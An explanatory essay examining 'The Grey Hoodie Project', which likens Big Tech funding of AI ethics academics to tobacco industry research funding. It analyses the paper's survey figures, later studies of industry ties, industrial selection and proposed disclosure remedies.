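# The Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tech funding of AI ethics research compared with Big Tobacco

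## The paper, its argument and the tobacco history behind it

Technology companies fund many university researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), including some who study whether AI harms people. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), the brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argue that this money can shape academic work on AI ethics much as cigarette companies' money once shaped research on smoking. They worry about the effect on policy, because governments ask academics for advice on regulating AI, and some of those academics have taken money from the companies that would be regulated.

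The argument depends on the idea of a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person whose judgment others rely on has an interest that could make that judgment less reliable, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when that company comes to trial, even if the judge never thinks about the shares. Saying that a researcher has a conflict is therefore not an accusation of dishonesty, and Abdalla and Abdalla write that the vast majority of academic work comes from skilled people who mean well.

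"The Grey Hoodie Project" defines "Big Tech" as 14 companies. Ten are American (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Uber), and the others are Alibaba and Huawei from China, Samsung from South Korea and Element AI from Canada. The list came from discussions and a vote with people outside the author team, and it omits doubtful cases such as Netflix, Oracle and Adobe. It is deliberately short, on the reasoning that adding companies could only strengthen the paper's results.

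When the paper came out, Mohamed Abdalla was a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto and Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School. Mohamed had interned at Google in the summer of 2017. He told the New Statesman in 2021 that he liked his team there and saw no malicious plan, but that it bothered him when senior executives passed the hardest questions at company-wide meetings to lawyers. Bad processes worried him even when he agreed with the outcome, because new leaders could later use the same process for other ends. The paper is likewise more critical of institutional arrangements than of people's motives.

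Mohamed discloses the internship and his funding in the acknowledgments. Most of the funding came from a Canadian government scholarship, the University of Toronto, the university's Centre for Ethics and the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research that gets about a third of its money from industry. Moustafa reports no conflicts. The brothers' broadest measure of financial ties includes past internships, so a professor with Mohamed's history would count as having a tie.

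In September 2020 the brothers posted a preprint, a version made public before peer review. The final version appeared in May 2021 at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society.

### The tobacco research programme

By the early 1950s the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer had reached ordinary readers. *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" in 1952, and demand for cigarettes then fell for the first time since the Great Depression. Tobacco companies turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its head, John Hill, convinced their chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 review.

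On 4 January 1954, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. The text is in *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, a document in the public archive of industry papers. The sponsors wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility" and pledged money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, would manage the research under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity", with advice from a board of scientists who had no stake in the cigarette business. In 1964 the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research.

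The council's conduct did not match the advertisement. Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a history for the European Environment Agency, describes internal Brown & Williamson papers which reveal that the industry set up the committee for public relations, to persuade people that nobody had proved smoking dangerous. The council had a scientific advisory board of respected researchers, but some grants never went before it. From 1966 industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects", and lawyers helped to choose the projects, design the research and spread the results. Law firms also paid for studies directly, including some on genes, stress and low-protein diets as alternative explanations for smokers' illnesses. Bero and four co-authors had earlier found, in *Lawyer control of the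 tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), that scientific merit "played little role" in the choice of outside projects.

Those special projects seem to have taken a small share of the money. In 1986 the council said it had given more than $130 million to independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 published papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this was good science. Most of it, though, had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco, which the companies had promised to investigate. An honest biologist could do sound work on a council grant and still help the companies, because the grant itself was useful to them.

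In a 1978 memo that Bero reproduces, Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that the council had begun "as a public relations effort" and had since taken on legal and political work. He said some special projects served to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in lawsuits or before legislators.

Outsiders know all this because the companies' internal files became public. In May 1994 an anonymous source calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who analysed them with Bero and other colleagues in *The Cigarette Papers*. Most of the material came out in 1998, when the industry settled lawsuits with the state of Minnesota and then with the attorneys general of 46 states. The second settlement made millions more documents public. *Seeking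 to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* records that it also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, and that a 2006 court ruling barred the US companies from rebuilding the council in form or function.

The title of the Abdallas' paper comes from Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry plan named after the laboratory coat. In the late 1980s, scientists were linking second-hand smoke to cancer, and governments were starting to restrict smoking in public places. Philip Morris and its law firm, Covington and Burling, planned to use supposedly independent scientists across Europe to oppose such restrictions. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science*, the project aimed to "resist and roll back smoking restrictions" and to "restore social acceptability of smoking". Notes from an industry meeting in London in February 1988 describe a proposal for teams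 of scientists in key countries, organised by one coordinating scientist and American lawyers. The teams would review the literature or do new work "to keep the controversy alive".

Steven Parrish, a Philip Morris executive, gave a milder account in sworn testimony that SourceWatch reproduces. He said the project sought scientists who had already expressed views on second-hand smoke and would be willing to repeat them to regulators, legislators and the press. Even on that account, the company could find scientists who agreed with it and give them an audience, without having to change anyone's mind.

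The Abdallas call their title an homage to Project Whitecoat. The grey hoodie is the programmer's counterpart to the white coat, and they use the phrase to mean "the buying out of technical academics".

### Four goals of funding research

Abdalla and Abdalla draw on the tobacco literature to identify four goals that an industry can pursue by funding academic research, and they look for each in the conduct of technology companies. They think the timing matches too, since both industries spent more on academia after public opinion turned against them and they faced the threat of legislation. They place that turn for technology companies in the second half of the 2010s, when it emerged that foreign agents had used Facebook to influence the 2016 US presidential election. They compare Mark Zuckerberg's opening statement to Congress in 2018 to the tobacco industry's "Frank Statement" because of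 what he left out about Facebook's earlier knowledge of abuses. The comparison is loose, since Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook had not done enough to prevent harm, while the cigarette companies admitted nothing.

The first of the four goals is a responsible public image. At a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received Council for Tobacco Research grants. The Abdallas' main technology example is the Partnership on AI (PAI), which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's influence on society and formulate best practices. Universities and non-profit groups also joined. Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned in 2020, saying it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This is evidence that the partnership had little influence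 on its corporate members, but not that it changed anyone's research. It also fits the complaint of another critic, whom the Abdallas quote, that the non-profits' presence served to legitimate the companies.

Money can also buy influence over universities and the events they hold. Imperial Tobacco used to fund an annual conference at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law, but withheld the money after law students there helped to bring criminal charges against Shoppers Drug Mart, a pharmacy chain, for selling tobacco to a minor. For technology, the Abdallas counted sponsors and organisers. NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least two Big Tech companies in its top tier of sponsors every year from 2015, and more than five in the most recent years. They found that all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had at least one organiser who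 worked, or had recently worked, for Big Tech. The exception covered AI in finance and featured the heads of AI at four big banks. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, had taken money from Google in all three years they checked, and from Microsoft and Facebook in two years each.

These figures show only that the companies were present, whereas in the Toronto case a sponsor punished a faculty for what its students did. Testing whether sponsorship affects what people present would require comparing the papers themselves, and Bero describes such a comparison for tobacco. The industry sponsored six of the 11 published symposia on second-hand smoke between 1965 and 1993. Of the symposium articles, 46% agreed with the industry's position that tobacco is not harmful, compared with 20% of a random sample of journal articles. The Abdallas make no such comparison for NeurIPS or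 FAccT.

The third goal, influence over research questions, matters most to the argument because it requires no threats or instructions. The Council for Tobacco Research steered money away from the health effects of smoking and towards the basic science of cancer. Where it could, the industry paid for work that blamed something else, including research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung disease. Abdalla and Abdalla describe Big Tech as a "pseudo-granting body" that influences researchers in a similar way. Professors need grants to run their laboratories. A company chooses which proposals to fund, and applicants learn what succeeds and write their next proposals accordingly. If the company regards fairness as a property that engineers can define and fix mathematically, it funds projects of that sort, and researchers who ask whether a system should exist at all have to look for money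 elsewhere. This can distort research without anyone intending it. The Abdallas think that it has already happened and that much of the fairness research of their day treated social problems as technical ones. Their most vivid example is a leaked Google instruction to "strike a positive tone", but it concerned the company's own scientists, and the Abdallas can only suggest that grants to universities might pass through similar checks.

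The last goal is to find receptive academics. Through Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no earlier connection to tobacco who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. For the technology industry, the Abdallas cite a former employee of Google's policy and public relations department who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Google has maintained that policy influence does not drive its collaborations with academic institutions "in any way". One former employee's account, set against a company's denial, is weaker evidence than the tobacco archive because, as the Abdallas acknowledge, no lawsuit had forced the technology companies to open their files.

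### The argument as premises and a conclusion

The brothers do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps. The following is a reconstruction.

1. Many academics who study AI ethics have financial ties to Big Tech.
2. Industry money shifts research even when nobody intends it to.
3. Tobacco is a sound guide to how this happens and how to respond.

Therefore, those who study the social effects of these companies' technology should be financially independent of them.

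To support their first premise, Abdalla and Abdalla examined faculty funding at four leading North American universities. They found that 58% of the AI ethics faculty whose funding they could establish had received money directly from Big Tech.

For the second premise they rely on studies from other fields, mostly medicine and public health, and on the account of grant-seeking above. They do not compare company-funded AI research with other AI research. They do point out that Google has used the same reasoning. In 2017 the company dismissed a report by the non-profit Campaign for Accountability that criticized its payments to academics, because the group took money from Oracle, which stood to gain from harm to Google. This is an effective debating point because it makes it awkward for Google to call its own funding harmless, but it cannot settle whether the funding does harm.

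The Abdallas say openly that the third premise serves two purposes. It gives readers a well-documented case, so that they know what to look for, and it uses their "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money to make them examine technology money more closely. While workshopping the paper, the brothers had met academics who could not see how funding might sway research and who trusted peer review to catch any bias. They answer that medicine and public health had peer review too, and nobody in those fields thought it a sufficient defence against tobacco.

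The paper also uses the tobacco comparison to argue for a remedy. Someone could accept the first two premises and ask only that researchers declare their funding. In tobacco control, however, the opening of the industry's files led health advocates to abandon partnership with the companies and to treat conflicts of interest as a problem in their own right. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 article, dates this change to the first studies of the documents in 1995. The Abdallas want a similar change for AI ethics. Their argument also assumes, mostly implicitly, that when the public relies on a group of experts, a serious risk of bias is reason enough to remove its source, without waiting for proof that any particular finding is wrong. The definition of conflict of interest makes this assumption natural, but independence has drawbacks, and the brothers allow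 that a complete break between universities and Big Tech may be impossible. They therefore limit their conclusion to people who study the effects of the technology on society, and regard company money as more acceptable for purely technical problems.

The second premise changed most between the two versions. In the abstract of the 2020 preprint, the brothers wrote that Big Tech "is actively distorting" the academic landscape, which they changed to "can actively distort" in the 2021 version. They also dropped the phrase "in a rigorous manner" from the description of their demonstration, and added that they do not claim Big Tech is intentionally trying to influence academia, "as we cannot prove this claim". They explain that the tobacco industry's intentions became visible only through litigation, and they think industry funding warps academia through perverse incentives, regardless of intent.

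The revision makes the thesis easier to defend because it no longer depends on a plot, but the brothers did not apply the change throughout the paper. They still state flatly that funding "warps", although in the abstract they now use only "can". They also still describe research funding there as "a tool used by Big Tech" to improve its image and to find academics "who can be leveraged", which implies intent. The title still refers to a secret recruitment plan made by people who knew exactly what they wanted.

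## How many AI ethics faculty had taken Big Tech money

The first premise is that many academics who study AI ethics have financial ties to Big Tech. The evidence for it comes mainly from a survey of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Abdalla and Abdalla took the names from the departments' websites and kept only tenured and tenure-track research professors, which left 267 people. They then read each person's website and CV. A professor counted as working on AI if the department listed AI among the professor's interests, and as "AI ethics faculty" if the professor had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

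The brothers used two measures. "Direct funding" means that a professor had ever won a grant or award from one of the 14 companies. "Financial association" also includes company money for a doctorate or postdoc and any past or present job at one of the companies, including internships and consulting. They coded each professor as yes, no or unknown, using "unknown" when a professor's website had too little information. They counted a CV that listed no company award as a "no", but acknowledge that some professors may have left awards off.

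The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts. The low figure is correct if none of the faculty whose status is unknown had a tie to Big Tech, and the high figure is correct if all of them did.

| Measure and group | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, all faculty | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Direct funding, AI faculty | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
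| Direct funding, AI ethics faculty | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| Financial association, all faculty | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| Financial association, AI faculty | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| Financial association, AI ethics faculty | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The 58% figure for direct funding of ethics faculty is 19 of the 33 professors whose answer the brothers knew, but there were 49 ethics faculty in all. The share of all 49 could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the other 16 had ever taken company money, to 71%, if all of them had. For a majority of the 49 to have had direct funding, at least six of the 16 must have had it. That is likely, since six of 16 is a lower rate than among the known professors, but the survey doesn't establish it. The brothers report the 39% beside the 58%, but elsewhere in the paper they write of "a majority (58%) of AI ethics faculty"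 without the qualification.

It is hard to guess whether most of the unknowns would be "yes" or "no". In a later study, *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues point out that people with more industry ties might be either less or more willing to post a CV. The true share could also be above 71%, because some of the 14 professors coded "no" may have had awards they did not list. The 39% is firmer, because the brothers found evidence for every "yes".

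The missing data affect the figure for financial association much less. Even if none of the 16 professors with unknown status had a tie, 32 of 49 (65%) would, so most AI ethics faculty in these four departments had some financial tie to Big Tech. However, 13 of the 32 qualified through a job, an internship or student funding, without a known award as faculty.

In the table on financial association among AI faculty, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley mistakenly repeat the figures for ethics faculty. The four schools therefore add up to 61 yes, 6 no and 36 unknown, while the stated total is 75, 10 and 50. The total is probably right, because it leaves 62 AI professors for Stanford and Berkeley together, the same number as in the table on direct funding. The ethics figures do add up.

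"The Grey Hoodie Project" counted Google as a funder 44 times across all 267 professors, more than any other company. Microsoft (25) was next, followed by Amazon (14), IBM and Facebook (13 each) and Nvidia (9). The school figures for Microsoft and IBM each differ from the stated total by one, which doesn't change the ranking. The counts add up to 118 for 77 funded professors, so some had more than one award.

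To see who writes about AI ethics for other scientists, the brothers also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries published after 2015 that matched "machine learning" together with "fairness", "bias", "ethics", "racist" or "disparity". They got 68 results. Removing pieces by the journals' own journalists left 51, of which 17 dealt with AI's effects on society. Ten of those 17 (59%) had at least one author with a past or present tie to a listed company. With so few articles, a single one changes the figure by about six points. Because one author with ties was enough to count a commentary, the share of authors with ties could be much lower than 59%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) describes the figure as a share of papers in "top AI journals", but *Nature* and *Science* are general science journals.

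### Reading the 58%

Ethics faculty were no more likely to have direct funding than AI faculty in general, at 58% for both. The figure for computer science as a whole was 52%, and the paper's bar chart makes this difference look larger because its axis does not start at zero, as the caption notes. Excluding the AI faculty, 29 of the 66 professors with known funding (44%) had a company award. Companies seem to have favoured AI as a subject, whether or not a professor also wrote about its ethics. The Grey Hoodie Project included the AI faculty because Big Tech's interest in AI in general might be "a large confounding factor", and for direct funding it appears to account for the whole difference.

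On the broader measure, 32 of the 33 ethics faculty (97%) had a tie, compared with 88% of AI faculty. At the AI faculty's rate, about 29 of the 33 would have had one, so the difference is about three people.

These figures are not evidence that companies singled out ethicists for grants, but a grant can create a conflict of interest even if they didn't.

A bigger problem is that having ever received an award is different from "looking to Big Tech for money", a phrase the brothers added in the 2021 version. Someone who won a small Microsoft award as a new professor and has relied on public grants ever since counts the same as someone whose laboratory would close without Google. The tables give neither amounts nor dates, but the brothers' account of how funders steer research depends on both, because it assumes that researchers need the money and expect to ask for it again. Testing that account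 would require data on how much of each laboratory's budget comes from companies.

The brothers suggest that old ties work differently, through repeated exposure to a company's view of ethics in a pleasant setting, which makes people more likely to adopt that view. They do not think that a company scholarship consciously biases a professor ten years later. Their explanation is plausible, but the survey collected no data on anyone's views.

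The Grey Hoodie Project also defines "AI ethics faculty" loosely. One paper on the subject is enough to qualify, so the group includes both computer vision researchers who once co-wrote something on biased data and people who have made AI ethics their career. It leaves out philosophers and lawyers who work on AI full time, because the study covered only computer science departments.

Nobody knows whether including them would have raised or lowered the figures. Philosophy used to attract little private money, but UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, who sees "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the last five years. In March 2026 the philosophy news site Daily Nous published *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), which names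 examples but cannot be used to calculate a rate because it leaves out philosophers without such work. A proper count would be difficult. A guest post on the same site, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), describes norms for disclosing conflicts in philosophy as "basically non-existent".

The brothers say that funding patterns at four elite universities do not generalise to all academics. They had the names of the 19 funded and 14 unfunded ethics professors and could have compared the two groups' papers, but with groups that small, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

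### Later counts

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for AI ethics faculty. The closest later survey covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Abdalla and colleagues picked one random author from each paper at ACL 2022, the field's flagship conference, which gave them 681 people after 20 withdrew or couldn't be contacted. Of the faculty with information online, 66% had received industry funding. The figure was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. These figures count funding from any company, not just the 14, so the 66% is not directly comparable with the earlier 58%. But the gap between the United States and Europe suggests that a survey of European departments in 2020 would have found a considerably lower percentage.

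The gap may be closing. Among students with information online, 74% had won a scholarship from a company or interned at one, and even in Europe the figure was 65%. The Grey Hoodie Project cautions that these data come from one conference and may not predict the students' funding once they become faculty.

They also checked how reliably people can find these ties in a CV. A new coder rechecked 20 of the authors and agreed with the first coder in 85% of cases on whether a person had company grants. Across all the questions, most disagreements arose because one coder missed an entry the other found. The Abdallas report no such check for their survey. Similar mistakes there would mostly have hidden ties, so its counts may be a little low.

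Most of the newer figures measure affiliation, the employer an author lists on a paper. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) matched the affiliations on 58,687 NLP papers against company and university names. They found at least one industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of the papers. The share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it ranged from 18% at workshops to 35% at EMNLP, a leading conference. Only 1,574 papers came from industry authors alone, so about nine in ten papers with an industry author also had authors from outside industry.

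Bosten and Kleinberg count every one of these papers as a conflict of interest, on what they call a strict definition. But counting affiliations doesn't measure funding. If a Google employee writes a paper with a professor, the paper is counted even if the university receives no money. A professor who has a large Google grant but lists only a university address is not counted. The Abdallas worry about academics whom the public takes to be independent, and an affiliation count leaves out many of them while including company employees whose employer is named on the first page.

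Gnewuch and Ruas counted funding instead, using the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Company money supported 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They treat these figures as a minimum because researchers sometimes omit or forget to acknowledge a funder. Omissions were large in a neighbouring field, where *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in half of the papers, while only one in five disclosed any.

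In NLP, measures of company involvement differ widely. About 11% of papers acknowledge company money, roughly a third of recent papers have an author employed by a company, and two thirds of the faculty surveyed had received company funding at some time. These figures can all be true, but even a single measure depends heavily on the method. For 2022, Abdalla and colleagues found company authors on 14% of NLP papers, while Bosten and Kleinberg found them on 36%. This is probably partly because Abdalla and colleagues searched for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which leaves out OpenAI among others, and their software missed some affiliations. Bosten and Kleinberg searched a narrower set of publications for brand names and any corporate abbreviation, such as "Ltd" or "GmbH".

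The most alarming figures tend to combine measures and cover only prominent work. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* cites an analysis by Birhane and colleagues, which found that nearly 80% of highly cited machine learning papers from 2018–19 had corporate ties through affiliation or funding. Company authors are much rarer across AI research as a whole. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, which uses a broad index of published articles with data up to 2025, finds them on only a small minority of papers. Company involvement is concentrated in the best-known venues and papers, and the four departments in the 2020 survey are similarly prominent.

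Recent counts of AI ethics and safety research also use affiliation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of how companies handle the ethics of their own AI. Academics took part in 87% of them and industry researchers in about 20%. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and splits the credit for joint papers between institutions. It credits academic institutions with 438 papers and companies with 255. Companies produced 37% of this safety work, compared with 29% of all the generative AI research in the same data. These figures don't show how many of the academics had company grants.

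### Company money for academics in 2026

A new survey would need a new list of companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not exist when the brothers collected their data, and it has become a large funder of research on AI's social effects. In June 2026 it announced an initial $200 million for research on jobs and the economy, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. The money is for outside researchers who study how to prepare society for AI's economic effects, according to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which lists five priorities, including AI's impact on workers inside firms and how to equip people for the transition.

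The amounts have grown quickly. A 2025 forerunner, described in Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, planned 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, or at most $2.5 million in total. The large programmes that the Abdallas mentioned in 2020 included a $20 million scheme on fairness in AI, which Amazon sponsored with the US National Science Foundation.

The new fund resembles what the brothers meant by a "pseudo-granting body", because a company with a stake in how governments respond to job losses chooses which questions about job losses to pay for. O'Connor (2026) discusses the offer in a September essay, *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, which calls the social sciences "funding-starved" and asks what they will lose by taking it.

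Anthropic is only one source of such money. Abdalla and colleagues traced company grants to faculty at ACL 2022 and found that Google's parent Alphabet had given 18% of them, IBM 11%, Microsoft 8% and Amazon 7%.

A count based on CVs can easily miss support that isn't money. Anthropic has given researchers free credits for using Claude since May 2025, and its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) reports that it has supported hundreds of projects. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) adds 10,000 subscriptions for scientists, free or at a discount for one year. Most of this support goes to fields such as biology and physics, where the company has less at stake in the findings than it does in research on AI's effects. A professor might list a grant of credits on a CV but would be unlikely to list a free subscription. The 2020 survey would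 also have left out an economist with money from Anthropic's fund, and it would have counted a computer scientist with the same grant as a "no" because Anthropic was not on the list.

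## Whether company funding changes research, and whether disclosure is enough

Ties to Big Tech were common in the four departments the brothers surveyed, but the ties matter only if they affect the research. Money could bias a field in at least four ways. Most crudely, a funder may suppress a result, or a researcher may slant one to please the funder. Researchers may also adjust their questions to win grants, then report the answers honestly. Over the years, they may come to see problems as the funder sees them. Finally, a company may fund honest people whose methods or topics already suit it, so that their work makes up more of the literature even though no individual changes. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner called this industrial selection in a 2017 paper.

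Abdalla and Abdalla argue mainly that funding leads researchers to adjust their questions and gradually adopt the funder's outlook. They don't accuse AI ethics faculty of altering results. Some of their examples fit industrial selection better, though they never use the term. They cite an Intercept article which reported that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had received advice on which "academic AI ethicists" his private foundation should fund. They also cite reporting on academics who had already published policy views that suited the companies, then received company money and published more in the same vein.

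If grants change researchers, a researcher's papers should look different before and after the first grant. Under industrial selection, each researcher's papers would look the same before and after, and only the mix of papers in the field would shift.

### How industrial selection works

Suppose 100 honest researchers study whether a product harms its users, and each publishes one paper a year. Fifty of them run short experiments and find harm 30% of the time. The other fifty follow users for years and find harm 60% of the time. Each year they publish 15 + 30 = 45 papers that report harm, or 45% of the total.

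A company then gives grants to the experimenters, who can now publish twice as much. Of their 100 papers, 30 report harm. The long-term researchers carry on as before, so 60 of 150 papers now report harm, or 40%.

Eventually a new generation of researchers takes over. Newcomers tend to learn the methods they read about, so suppose they choose methods in proportion to the number of papers that use them. Out of 150 newcomers, 100 run short experiments and 50 do long-term studies. The company again doubles the experimenters' output, and the share falls to 36%.

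| Stage | Papers from short experiments | Papers from long-term studies | Papers reporting harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 50 | 50 | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Company doubles the experimenters' output | 100 | 50 | 60 of 150 | 40% |
| Newcomers copy methods, company doubles again | 200 | 50 | 90 of 250 | 36% |

Nobody has changed a result. Even if the company stopped paying now, as long as the next newcomers chose their methods in the same way, 80% of them would run short experiments and the share would stay at 36%.

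The example doesn't show which method is more accurate. Short experiments can miss harms that build up slowly, while in long-term studies, harm that appears to come from the product may come from something else that changed in users' lives. If the short experiments are more accurate, the company's money has improved the literature, but the company didn't need to consider accuracy when choosing whom to fund. The numbers also depend on the example's assumptions. If both methods found harm equally often, the grants wouldn't change the share of studies that find harm, and a public funder could cancel the effect by paying for more long-term studies.

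*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs, which treat irregular heartbeats, were safe and effective. The funding often made those scientists prominent. In 1989 a large trial found that two of the drugs raised the death rate among people who had survived heart attacks.

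### Evidence from other fields and from social media

In several other fields, researchers with industry funding reach different conclusions from those without it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that studies paid for by makers of drugs and medical devices routinely report higher effectiveness, and that scientists funded by tobacco companies were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Reviewers funded by the soda industry were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. In a 1998 study of review articles on passive smoking, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found that authors with tobacco industry ties were far more likely to call it harmless, and that the quality of the reviews did not explain the difference.

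This is good evidence that industry ties and favourable findings go together. It is weaker evidence that the ties caused the findings, since a tobacco company could have sought out reviewers who already doubted the harm. Favourable findings are also easier to identify in medicine, where trials test whether a drug works. Many AI ethics papers propose a definition of fairness or argue for a policy, and it can be hard to say which conclusion a company would prefer.

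Findings can also shift through choices that are each defensible. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two studies involving Meta, Facebook's parent company. In the first, on Facebook's benefits for well-being, company researchers used a lenient test, counting a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 10% of the time. In the second, Meta staff and outside academics asked people to leave Facebook before the 2020 US election and found a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong 1.5% of the time. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers raised this figure to 7.6% and did not count the drop as significant, though it would have passed the first study's test. However, such corrections are normal in a study with many outcomes, and the two papers appeared 14 years apart, so the difference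 may only reflect stricter statistical standards.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, which Bak-Coleman and three co-authors posted in January 2026, is the closest thing to a field-wide test in technology research. They collected 295 articles about social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public data for each author's funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, jobs at those companies, and joint work with their employees. A paper had a "disclosable tie" if any author had such a link within the journal's period for declaring interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

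By this measure, 49% of the papers had a tie, but only 20% showed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Joint work was the most common kind of tie, so the 49% does not measure funding alone. It probably undercounts ties, though. When the researchers checked editors' CVs against the public data, the data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

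Half of the papers had a tie to a company, but only 21% of the authors did. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and those with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. Of 80 academics who had edited the papers, 34% had a tie. Industrial selection would produce this concentration, but so would companies approaching scientists who were already well known.

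The researchers then sorted the papers into five topics by the works they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on "platform dynamics". In the other three topics (mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis), they were about as common as in the whole sample. This fits the worry that companies prefer research into how users' behaviour causes a problem over research into how the product does. There were nearly twice as many misinformation papers as platform papers, but the misinformation papers were cited about half as often on average. As in the invented example, a topic can take up more of the literature even if its individual papers don't interest other scientists more.

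The study cannot show whether company money led scientists to study misinformation or went to scientists who already studied it. Research methods may also explain the pattern. The platform papers stood out for words about network structure and dynamics, and people who model networks on a computer may need less outside money than people who run experiments. A paper's topic also doesn't determine its findings, since a paper about misinformation can be very critical of Facebook.

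The result concerns social media, a related subject, so it applies to AI ethics only by analogy. A direct test would compare the conclusions of AI ethics papers with and without company funding on the same question. It would need readers who rate the conclusions without knowing who funded each paper, and funding records that begin before each author's first grant.

### Disclosure, pooled money and separation

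The Abdallas want every researcher to post their complete funding information and all past affiliations online. Missing information was the biggest obstacle to their own survey, and with full records, people could check whether a researcher's work changes after a grant.

Funding records would not remove the bias from industrial selection. In the invented example, a reader with full records could sort the first 150 papers by funder and see that 30% of company-funded papers report harm, compared with 60% of the others. But the literature would still contain 100 papers of one kind and 50 of the other. Someone reading a single funded paper might also wrongly assume that the money had changed its result, when the author would have found the same thing without it. Sorting by funder becomes unreliable in the next generation, because a newcomer who learned from the literature to run short experiments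 but takes no company money has nothing to declare.

Disclosure also depends on researchers knowing what counts as a competing interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers whose authors named a technology company as a funder but still declared no competing interests. They attribute this to lenient norms rather than concealment, and suggest repeated prompts during submission, shared databases of interests, and penalties that include retraction.

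Most AI research appears at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require authors to declare their funding and competing interests, but only in the final version of a paper, because reviewers judge anonymous manuscripts. As a result, only readers could take a company's funding into account. FAccT's organisers publish a statement on sponsorship, although the Abdallas doubt that it prevents unconscious bias.

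Pooling the money does more to reduce the incentive to please a funder. The Abdallas suggest that companies might give only to national funding bodies or departments, not to individuals. If a company cannot see or choose the applicants, the applicants have little reason to tailor their questions to it, and the company cannot select the methods it likes. But this depends heavily on how the fund is set up. Amazon's joint programme with the National Science Foundation covered one topic, fairness in AI, so it favoured that topic whoever picked the winners. The Council for Tobacco Research was also a central body, but it did not keep the industry's lawyers out.

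"The Grey Hoodie Project" also calls for universities to publish their position on direct company funding, but leaves open what that position should be. A university could refuse contracts that let a funder block publication. This would guard against one way funders can alter findings, but it wouldn't affect which projects get money.

They also propose holding AI ethics research to stricter rules and moving it out of computer science departments. The move would most directly address the problem of researchers adopting a funder's outlook, because ethicists would work among colleagues who depend less on the industry. But they would also be further from the people who understand the systems, and they could still apply for company grants.

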